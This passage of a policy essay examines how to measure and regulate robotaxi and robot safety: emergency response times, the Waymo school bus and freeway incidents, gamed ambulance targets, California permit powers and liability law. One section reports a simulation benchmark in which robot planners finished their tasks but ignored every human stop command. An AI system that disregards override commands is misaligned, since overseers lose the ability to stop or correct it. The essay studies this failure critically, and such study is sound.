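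The calculation for staged injuries also works for hotline calls. If calls are independent, a company that answers exactly 95% of them in time has a 5.1% chance of answering 58 in a row in time, and a 4.8% chance of answering 59 (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). A regulator therefore needs 59 timely answers in a row to be 95% confident that the company answers at least 95% of calls in time. If one answer is late, the regulator needs a sample of 93 calls. Ten timely answers out of ten are too few to rule out, at the same confidence level, that the company answers one call in four late.

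San Francisco's dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo during the blackout. Even if Waymo had answered them all promptly, that would have proved little, because a company that answers 95% of calls in time has a one-in-five chance of answering 31 in a row in time. The calls were also far from independent, because one surge of requests delayed many of them.

Fifty-nine prompt answers on quiet weekday afternoons are almost no evidence of how quickly an operator would answer on a Saturday night with the traffic lights out. The sample has to include nights, weekends and busy periods. A small operator may not receive 59 real emergency calls in a year, so test calls would have to make up the difference.

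### A wrong answer about a school bus

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside met a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes what happened next:

1. The Waymo car, coming from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop.
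2. Three cars driven by people passed the bus.
3. The Waymo car asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth human driver passed the bus.
5. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus with its stop arms still out, and a car behind it followed.

There was no crash. The software had correctly stopped the vehicle, and the human assistant's wrong answer let it continue. The assistant worked in Michigan, so a slow link to an overseas centre, one of Senator Markey's concerns, cannot explain the error. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its account does not give the assistant's reply time. A measure based only on speed would score a wrong answer after two seconds higher than a right one after ten.

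To judge the answer, an investigator needs the images the assistant saw. If the stop arms were plainly visible, the assistant made a mistake. If a passing car hid them, the fault may lie with a screen that offered "yes" and "no" but not "I can't tell". A regulator could show the saved images to several trained reviewers who do not know what the assistant answered or what the car did. The review should include a random sample of uneventful requests, because most wrong answers probably never lead to a complaint.

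The incident also shows how hard recurrence is to judge. Waymo had told NHTSA on 10 December 2025 that it would recall 3,067 vehicles for a software update to address the problem. By then, Austin's school district had counted at least 19 violations, and they continued after the recall, according to School Bus Fleet. The NTSB is examining the 12 January case and another two days later. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reports a further case on 25 March.

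Waymo could reasonably argue that a human error in January was a different fault from the one it had tried to fix in December, but the children boarding the bus faced the same danger. A regulator should therefore record separately whether the cause recurred and whether the outcome did. Otherwise, a company could attribute every repeat to a new cause and report no recurrences.

The same centre in Novi responded better to the Santa Monica crash. One of its assistants called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. According to the NTSB, the child had got up and walked to the pavement, and reported minor injuries. Unlike the woman in the Cruise crash, the child was out of the car's way, so moving the car appears to have been correct.

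### What happened to the eight-minute ambulance target

For years, English ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of calls about possibly life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, compared English services with those elsewhere in the United Kingdom that had the same target. Only England made the target part of a public rating, starting in 2002. A service that missed it badly could receive zero stars, which put its chief executive at risk of losing their job.

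The pressure had an effect. Only three English services met the target in 2000–01, but 26 of 31 reported meeting it in 2004–05. In Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland, services reached fewer than 60% of these patients in time. The authors conclude that measurement changes behaviour when it threatens an organisation's reputation.

Some of the English improvement was false. Health inspectors found that staff at about a third of the services had "corrected" recorded times. Normally the number of responses declines gradually from one minute to the next, but some services had a spike at eight minutes and very few responses just after it. To detect this, the inspectors used the calls between 7:01 and 8:00 to predict the number in the following minute, and compared the prediction with the record. One service had a spike at every whole minute, caused by careless rounding.

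Bevan and Hamblin report that corrections improved a service's result by at most 6%, while real gains since 1999 were as high as 20%. They were more troubled by vague definitions. The share of emergency calls classed as life-threatening varied fivefold between services, so the services were not all measuring the same thing.

An official audit in 2006 found that six of the 31 ambulance services had misreported response times. Some started the clock late, and some had not synchronised the switchboard's clock with the paramedics'. Others changed a call's urgency afterwards to fit the response time. At the former Wiltshire service, control-room staff altered the times of nearly 600 of the most urgent calls between April 2005 and July 2006. Inspectors had named the service among the worst offenders up to three years earlier.

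#### Distortion without false records

Staff can also meet a response-time target in ways that defeat its purpose, even if they record every time honestly. Ambulance dispatchers had at most 60 seconds to assess most calls before the clock started. *Ambulance Response Programme Evaluation of Phase 1 and Phase 2* (Turner, Jacques and colleagues, 2017) describes how services therefore sent several vehicles to one patient to "stop the clock" and cancelled the spare ones, while other patients waited.

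A trial that began in 2015 gave dispatchers more time to assess all but the most urgent calls. Of 30 indicators, 23 improved, and services reached more of the second most urgent group within eight minutes. Turner and colleagues estimated that the change could free more than 10,000 vehicles or crews a week across England for other incidents. They found no serious harm to patients from the extra time and judged four minutes the best limit.

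The researchers also questioned the target's medical basis. A faster response clearly helps people in cardiac arrest, but there is little evidence that it improves survival in other emergencies. Cardiac arrests make up less than 5% of ambulance work, according to *Prioritizing novel and existing ambulance performance measures through expert and lay consensus*. That study recommends a broader set of measures, including patient safety and the accuracy of the first assessment.

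#### The later reforms

In 2017 England replaced the eight-minute target with average and 90th-percentile standards, which together cover every emergency call. One aim was to manage the longest, or "tail", waits better, according to the ministerial statement published by Parallel Parliament (2017). Other changes closed particular loopholes.

| Loophole | Present rule |
|---|---|
| A bystander's defibrillator could stop the clock | It no longer does |
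| A lone paramedic could stop the clock without being able to take the patient to hospital | Outside the most urgent category, if the patient needs emergency transport, the clock runs until the vehicle that provides it arrives |
| Staff could change a call's urgency after the event | Nobody may change the category once a vehicle has arrived |

At least one gap remains, because the clock restarts if a patient's condition worsens and a clinician's reassessment moves the case to a higher category. If a patient waits 30 minutes, deteriorates and is moved to a higher category, and an ambulance arrives six minutes later, the response time is recorded as six minutes. The crew could not have known earlier that the case was so urgent, which is a reason to restart the clock, but the recorded time leaves out the first 30 minutes. For a robotaxi that stalls in a quiet lane and later blocks an ambulance,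 the record should show the response time measured from each event.

Better measurement did not increase the number of ambulances. According to NHS Providers, the average Category 2 response time in June 2026 was far above the 18-minute standard, and also above the 30-minute target that NHS England had temporarily set in its place.

### Safeguards against gaming

The first safeguard is a timestamp that the company cannot alter, such as a dispatch centre's record of a call. For events that only the company sees, its system could send each timestamp to the regulator's server as the event happens. Staff could still add a correction, but the original would remain.

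Auditors can then look for the pattern that exposed the ambulance services. Suppose a hotline's log shows 60 calls answered after 15 to 20 seconds, 52 after 20 to 25, 45 after 25 to 30, and only six after 30 to 35. That drop is suspicious but does not prove fraud, because an alarm at 25 seconds might make staff hurry. Comparing the log with the dispatcher's own would show whether the times are accurate. Auditors should examine every very long incident and a random sample of the rest, and employees need a way to contact them. The 2006 ambulance audit followed a tip from whistle-blowers at one service.

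Each speed measure also needs a second measure alongside it that gets worse if the company cheats. Bevan and Hamblin suggested pairing ambulance response times with the share of cardiac arrest patients whose hearts start beating again. If the times improved but that share did not, inspectors would know to look more closely. Similar pairs could work for robots.

| Speed measure | How a company could game it | Paired measure |
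|---|---|---|
| Time to answer the hotline | Pick up before seeing the scene | Time until staff carry out the caller's request |
| Time to answer the machine | Choose a reply without studying the images | Share of replies that independent reviewers judge correct |
| Clearance time | Move the car without checking who is near it | Contacts with people or objects just after it restarts |
| Time to report | File promptly with facts missing | Later additions of facts that staff already knew |

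Unannounced drills, which are useful for testing detection and remote staff, can also supply the 59 calls. Inspectors should place the calls through real dispatch centres, because staff may learn to recognise an inspector's number. Spread over a year, 59 calls is little more than one a week. Some calls should involve cases where the car should stay where it is, or the drills will teach staff that moving the car quickly is always correct.

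### Testing override and recovery before deployment

All these measures require incidents or drills with working fleets. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedGovBench*, tried to test some of the same abilities in a simulator before deployment. Their benchmark covers seven properties of robot systems:

- whether the robot uses only the abilities it has permission to use
- whether it notices when its sensors or other conditions degrade
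- how it recovers from failures
- whether its rules still work in a new setting
- whether it stays within its permissions after a software update
- how it responds when a human intervenes
- whether it keeps a complete record.

The experiment covered five protocols in simulated homes, with 25 scenarios for each protocol. In the recovery scenarios, the researchers made a grasp fail, blocked the robot's path or let one of its functions time out. In the override scenarios, a simulated supervisor told the robot mid-task to stop or change what it was doing. About a fifth of all scenarios had no fully correct solution, for example because two rules conflicted.

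| System | Tasks completed, all scenarios | Override commands detected | Override commands obeyed | Recovery score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner that chooses the most feasible action | 90% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Planner that aims only to finish the task | 90% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| The same planner with added checks and a log | 70% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Planner that writes its own code | 88% | 56% | 40% | 1.00 | 0.64 |

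The results show that a robot can do its job well and still be impossible to interrupt. In the override scenarios, the first two planners completed every task but never detected a command. The planner with added checks obeyed every command but completed only about half the tasks, partly because some of the commands were to stop.

The overall score, however, has the same averaging problem. A robot that ignored every human command still scored 0.72 out of 1 because it did well on other measures. The delay measure has the same flaw as the ambulance rule on missing times. The two planners that never noticed a command recorded a delay of zero, the best possible result, while the planner that obeyed every command recorded a delay of 0.5. A regulator should treat a missed command as a failure and set a minimum override score that other scores cannot offset.

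The recovery test did not distinguish between the systems. Each scored almost 1.0 even though it completed fewer than half of its recovery tasks. Qin and colleagues explain that the scenarios were too easy, because a robot that simply tried again rarely broke a rule.

The strongest system also had checks designed for the problems in the test, so its win is not surprising. The researchers included two outside designs to reduce this circularity, but they tested simplified imitations of them. They also wrote the standard for correct behaviour themselves, and they acknowledge that no study has shown whether systems with high scores have fewer incidents in real use. Developers might learn to pass the benchmark without making their robots easier to control. The perfect override result comes from only 25 scenarios, so the true rate of missed commands could still be about one in nine.

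The override scenarios are still a useful model for a physical test. An inspector could tell a humanoid to stop while it carries a pan, climbs a step or leans over a bed, and time how long the robot takes to stop safely. A simulator cannot fully reproduce the weight of the pan or a wet floor, but an inspector can use one to screen out, with little effort, a robot that does not detect the command.

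### Grading the fire-station stoppage

We can now grade the response to the hypothetical robotaxi that blocked a fire station at 14:00. Suppose the records also show four facts. The assistant suggested a way out, but the car's software rejected it at 14:04. The assistant did not ask for a field worker until 14:09. The company's report left out the firefighter's call, though the company had logged it. Five weeks after the software fix, another of the company's cars stopped across the same exit.

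| Measure | Finding | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Detection time | 1 minute | Acceptable |
| Time to a competent human | 2 minutes from the car's request; the call handler who answered the firefighter in 20 seconds could not move the car | Poor |
| Correctness of the action | Holding the car still was right once the software had rejected the path; waiting to send a field worker was wrong | Mixed |
| Clearance time | 14 minutes, with a fire engine blocked | Poor |
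| Completeness of the report | Omitted a call that the company had logged | Fail |
| Recurrence | Same outcome after the fix; cause not yet known | Fail on outcome, open on cause |

The grades are judgements, and a regulator would need to publish the thresholds behind them in advance. The table helps locate the delay. The field worker needed five minutes to arrive and drive the car away. If the assistant had asked for a field worker at 14:05, when it was clear that the car would not move by itself, the fire engine could have left at 14:10 instead of 14:14.

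## Penalties, permits and liability

A poor grade has an effect only if somebody can act on it. In California, the DMV can restrict or withdraw a company's permit, police can issue the company a notice, and an injured person can sue for damages.

### California's permit powers

Under its deployment rules, the California DMV can restrict a permit when it thinks a full suspension is unnecessary. It can:

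- reduce the number of cars in an area
- exclude particular places, types of road or weather
- shorten the hours of operation
- require a test driver or support worker on board.

The department can also suspend or revoke the permit, but none of these measures imposes a fine. The grounds include misleading data, failure to answer a request for information, a breach of the deployment rules and an unreasonable risk of injury. The department normally has to give 30 days' written notice, and a company that wants a hearing before the order takes effect must request one within ten days.

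Thirty days is too long to wait if cars are driving towards road workers, so the DMV can act without notice when it finds an *imminent hazard*. The California DMV defines this as an operating condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the cars keep running until an investigation is complete. The department does not have to wait for a crash. It can also act at once if a company has misrepresented safety information, which was one of its grounds for suspending Cruise. (One clause in the deployment rules ties immediate restrictions to "testing", apparently through a drafting slip, but another clause covers deployment.)

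A company that receives an immediate order has five days to request a hearing, and the DMV must hold it within 21 days of the request. The order stays in force in the meantime.

To have a restriction lifted, the company must submit data describing how it has addressed the problem. The DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied, but the rule sets no deadline for its decision and no minimum amount of evidence. A strict regulator might want 95% confidence that the company's cars wrongly enter fewer than one in 1,000 closed construction zones. By the rule of three, this would require about 3,000 independent encounters without an error. If the state has barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, these encounters would have to come from simulation and from test drives with a person at the wheel.

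### The Waymo freeway restriction of November 2026

The DMV used its power to restrict road types against Waymo just over six months after it adopted the new rules on 28 April. The dates below come mainly from Kelety (2026), *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*; Nusca (2026), *What California regulators want from Waymo*; and CBS News.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
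|---|---|
| April and May | Waymo cars fail to recognise ramp closures and construction zones in California and Arizona; the DMV later cites incidents on 18 May |
| May | Waymo stops freeway rides |
| June | Waymo recalls nearly 3,900 vehicles |
| Late July | Freeway rides begin to return |
| 5 November | Three cars enter an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass highway patrol vehicles that are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 |
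| 11 November | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways; Waymo suspends freeway rides in all its markets |
| 17 November | The DMV makes the restriction public |

Elliot Slade, a passenger in May, told CBS News that his car sped up despite construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance. In November, according to Potter, an officer on Interstate 280 swerved in front of the car to slow it down.

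Accounts differ on who stopped the freeway service in May. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) and the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) describe a voluntary pause. CBS News and Nusca mention an earlier restriction, as did the DMV in November. If the DMV imposed a restriction in May, the November order was its second attempt to control the same problem.

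The November order covers Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo can still carry passengers on city streets, and it says it is continuing freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations before the ban ends.

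#### A poor record or a failed correction?

The DMV imposed the restriction mainly because Waymo's earlier correction had failed. It found an imminent hazard because of "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working, and it stressed that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over those in May. The condition for lifting the order also concerns corrective action.

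Waymo's general safety record cannot explain the order, since the company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and said that nobody was hurt on US 101. But the crash figure excludes motorways, so it does not resolve the DMV's concern either. Waymo's record in closed freeway work zones is more relevant, and it was poor. Potter reports that the company's June recall filing described more than a dozen incursions into these zones, which is hard to reconcile with Waymo's description of the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". The repeated incursions made a stronger case for a ban than a single mistake in May and another in November would have.

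Legally, the order is a preventive measure rather than a punishment, though it is expensive for Waymo. WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) quotes Koopman, who called the order "more of a firm hand than we've seen before" and thought the greatest cost would be the loss of airport trips. The order is far milder than the suspension that ended Cruise's driverless service in California. Waymo's cars can keep driving where the evidence for their safety is best, which avoids most of the injuries that might result from grounding the whole fleet.

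The DMV acted six days after the cars entered the closure on US 101 and told the public six days after that. Road crews had good reason to want to know sooner, and a regulator that can restrict a permit at once should be able to announce the restriction the same day.

#### The position now

Waymo has since filed two federal recalls, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. The first covers the closed-lane fault, for which Waymo was still working on a remedy when it filed. The second covers a fault at junctions where a person directs traffic. It followed a collision involving an officer, and Waymo had already sent out an update. In KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), the journalist Andrew Hawkins said on 23 November that the whole fleet had received an update for the problems behind the ban.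 He may have been describing the second fix, because Engadget reported no completed fix for the freeway fault.

The DMV does not appear to have lifted the restriction by early December. It could go further, because an open recall of the driving software is grounds for immediately suspending the affected cars. But it should use this power carefully, because if every recall led to a suspension, companies would have a reason to delay admitting defects, and the DMV would learn of them later.

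### Notices of noncompliance

A permit order is too severe a response to one illegal turn. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but had nobody to ticket, because California's traffic citations applied to human drivers. The notice of noncompliance covers such violations. DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026) that the notice goes to the manufacturer because the manufacturer is responsible for correcting the car's behaviour.

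Officers have been able to issue notices since 1 July 2026. The California Assembly paper gives 1 January, but the regulation specifies July. The officer must confirm that the automated system was engaged and record the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the number plate. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it for priority review. To mark it, the officer must reasonably believe that the car's driving posed a danger to others.

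Summaries also differ on when the 72 hours begin. Under the statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, they begin when an officer issues the notice, but the DMV may choose another timeframe. The DMV's regulation starts them when the company receives the notice. If an officer leaves a notice in a car on Friday evening and an employee finds it on Monday morning, the company could argue that the 72 hours began on Monday. A regulator could close this gap by treating a notice left in the car as received when the officer tells remote staff about it.

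The DMV then reviews the incident and may demand video and sensor data. Under the statute, a notice does not create a presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company can dispute the notice. This is fair, since an officer may misread a manoeuvre the car made to avoid a hazard.

#### The missing penalty

The California Assembly paper objects that a notice has no specified penalty and that it is unclear what the DMV will do with one. A human driver who runs a red light pays a fine and can lose their licence after enough violations. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) warns companies that missing the 72-hour or 24-hour reporting deadline may lead to restriction, suspension or revocation, but it lists no consequence for running a red light.

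An earlier draft of AB 1777 would have gone further and held manufacturers liable for traffic violations. The Judicial Council of California, the policy body for the state's courts, opposed that version in *Assembly Bill 1777 (Ting), as amended July 1, 2024* (2024). The legislature has since set a fine for robotaxi companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes, Moon reports in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026).

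Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026) paraphrases Koopman's reply to the objection: a fine of a few hundred dollars means little to a large technology company. A documented record of violations gives the DMV grounds to act on a pattern. Assemblymember Ting's office (2024) made a similar case for the bill, arguing that with enough data the DMV could track safety and adjust permits.

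A simple calculation supports Koopman. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week, or about 26 million a year. If police across the country wrote it 1,000 tickets a year at $300 each, the fines would total $300,000, or just over one cent per ride, which is far less than the cost of losing access to freeways.

Counting notices is useful only if the count can lead to action, but the rule sets no number that should trigger a review. The raw count would also mislead, because a large fleet in a heavily policed city will receive more notices than a small one elsewhere. The DMV could divide notices by miles driven, which companies already report, and publish a threshold for each type of violation. Three priority notices for the same fault after a claimed fix might trigger an automatic review. A company would then know in advance what could follow a failed correction, which Waymo could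 not have known in May.

### Negligence in the particular event

A permit restriction protects people from future harm but doesn't compensate anyone a car has already injured. An injured person usually has to sue, and what they must prove depends on which legal claim they bring.

In the United States, proving that a product's design is defective can require showing that a safer design was reasonably possible. For driving software, this may mean hiring experts to examine code and training data, which could cost more than the compensation for a broken wrist. William Widen, a law professor, and Koopman proposed a simpler approach in *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023). A "computer driver" would owe the same duty of care as a competent human driver, and the manufacturer would be responsible when the car's driving fell short. A court would ask whether a careful person would have driven that way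 in that situation, as it does after an ordinary crash.

Under this test, a low crash rate is no defence. A robotaxi company would be responsible for a car that ran a red light, however many crashes its fleet had avoided, just as a surgeon with an excellent record is still responsible for leaving a sponge in a patient.

The Cruise crash shows how the test would work. Exponent thought that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, so the first impact might not have been negligent. It also thought that an alert human would have investigated before driving on, so dragging the pedestrian would probably have been negligent. A comparison based on the fleet's average could not distinguish the first impact from the dragging.

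Under this test, a company whose fleet really has 82% fewer injury crashes would have far fewer claims to pay than the drivers it replaced. Critics can object that computers make different mistakes from people, so a car that avoids a hundred crashes that humans would have caused may have a few that any human would have avoided, and its maker would have to pay for those. The test is harder to apply where no human comparison exists, such as in deciding how a humanoid robot should fall.

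Response-time rules can help an injured person prove negligence. California courts may presume negligence when someone breaks a safety rule and causes the kind of harm the rule is meant to prevent to someone it is meant to protect. If a company left a dispatcher on hold for ten minutes while its car blocked an ambulance, the patient could rely on the 30-second limit. They would still have to show that the delay made their condition worse, which is often the hardest part.

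### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were careless. It also makes claims easier to prove by requiring companies to disclose evidence and by establishing several presumptions in favour of injured people.

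A claimant first has to present enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes the following unless the company rebuts it:

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company did not disclose evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
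| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

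Good records protect a careful company as well as the person its robot injured. Suppose the humanoid that fell on a visitor and broke her wrist had been sold after the directive applied, and the accident had happened in the EU. The visitor might argue that a robot that topples during ordinary tidying has obviously malfunctioned. The maker could rebut the presumption of defect with joint readings showing that somebody had pulled the robot over. If the maker refused to hand over those readings after a court order, the court would presume a defect for that reason alone.

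The disclosure duty covers only evidence the company has, so a maker that records nothing has nothing to disclose. The presumption for difficult cases would help the claimant, but she would still have to show that a defect was likely. A separate duty to keep incident records, which the draft standard for an ethical black box could support, would ensure that makers have evidence to disclose.

The directive also covers faults introduced by software updates, and the lack of an update needed for safety, while these remain within the manufacturer's control. In such cases, a manufacturer could not escape liability by showing that a robot was safe when it left the factory. The directive provides compensation for injury, certain property damage and lost data, but not for purely financial loss. A shopkeeper who lost sales because a stalled robotaxi blocked customers would have to rely on national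 law. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a companion proposal on fault-based claims involving AI, so negligence also remains largely a matter of national law.

### Why blame should not stop with the remote worker

When a remote assistant gives a wrong answer, the mistake can be traced to a specific person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the danger of that person becoming a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, in which public accounts focused on operators who had to make sense of confusing machines.

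After the Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors decided not to charge the company. They charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The NTSB found that she had been looking at her phone, but it also criticised Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and for failing to guard against the inattention that tends to set in when a machine does most of the driving.

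A remote assistant has even less control than Vasquez did. The company decides how many people are on shift, which questions the cars send, what the screen shows and whether assistants can answer "I can't tell". In the stress case modelled earlier, 22 assistants had enough work for 83, nearly four times what they could handle, and some would have hurried. Punishing the assistant who made the mistake would leave staffing unchanged for the next blackout.

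Blaming the worker also discourages the honest reports on which a confidential system like aviation's would depend.

Investigators of aviation and medical accidents sometimes use a *substitution test*, which asks whether another trained person with the same information and workload might well have made the same mistake. If so, the fault probably lies with how the work was organized. In the Austin school bus case, reviewers applying the test would look at the saved images under the same time pressure as the assistant, because someone with ten minutes to study a picture will find a stop arm that a hurried assistant missed. Individual penalties still make sense for an employee who fails the test by deliberately ignoring an ambulance crew or falsifying a log.

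The law can keep responsibility with the permit holder even when contractors do the work. Employers are generally liable for what their employees do at work, but companies may try to avoid this liability by using contractors (Cruise used them as remote assistants). California's permit rules partly address this problem by letting the DMV suspend a permit when the company, a contractor or another agent submits misleading information. Lawmakers could also make permit holders responsible for every answer that remote staff give a car.

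### Who has authority: the states or Washington

American law divides responsibility for cars between the federal government and the states. NHTSA sets safety standards for vehicles and can require a recall when it finds a defect. States license drivers, write traffic laws and decide who may operate on their roads. A driverless car blurs this division because its software is part of the vehicle and also does the driving.

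Federal law requires a state vehicle safety standard to be identical to any federal standard in force for the same aspect of performance. No federal standard yet covers how well an automated system must drive, which leaves California considerable freedom. The state still dropped its planned override requirement after companies objected that vehicle design was a federal matter.

The freeway order is close to the boundary between regulating traffic and regulating vehicle performance. A ban from a type of road looks like traffic regulation, but Waymo can end it only by showing that its software recognises construction zones, which is a matter of performance. If the federal government adopted a standard for that ability, companies could argue that California no longer had the power to demand more. This matters in practice because the national strategy of September 2026 includes a promise of early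 work on performance standards for automated driving, although the strategy itself does not displace any state rule.

Congress could settle the matter. The SELF DRIVE Act, which the House passed in 2017 but the Senate never voted on, would have barred states from setting their own rules on the design, construction or performance of automated driving systems. A successor introduced in 2026 would require safety cases nationally and limit state regulation. Mullin's bill would instead add a federal hotline requirement, and Markey's would set standards for remote staff. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

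Companies have a reasonable case for national rules. A car cannot easily change its equipment when it crosses from California into Nevada, and a developer should not have to design 50 versions of a voice link. NHTSA also monitors crashes across the country and can require a repair in every state.

The federal government has been slower than California to act on the incidents themselves. In July the Department of Transportation warned that a driverless car unable to deal safely with first responders "is a danger to the general public", according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. The warning set no binding time limit, whereas California's limits had already been in force for a week. In November the state stopped driverless freeway service within six days. A recall requires a company to repair a fault, but does not normally keep its cars off a particular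 kind of road until the repair is ready.

Either side can cite Waymo's decision to also stop freeway rides in Arizona, Florida and Texas, as evidence that one active state can protect people elsewhere or that California can in effect set policy for states whose voters have no say in it. A sensible division would have the federal government regulate the equipment and the minimum driving ability. States would keep the power to set response times, enforce traffic law and restrict operations after an incident, because how quickly a company answers a fire chief depends on its staff, not the car's design.

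A national standard would still leave most lawsuits possible. The federal vehicle safety statute provides that meeting a standard does not exempt a company from liability under common law, which judges develop through cases. But in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a claim over a missing air bag because the federal rule had deliberately given carmakers a choice of restraints. If Congress or NHTSA writes a standard for automated driving, it should state whether a company that meets the standard can still be found negligent in a particular crash.
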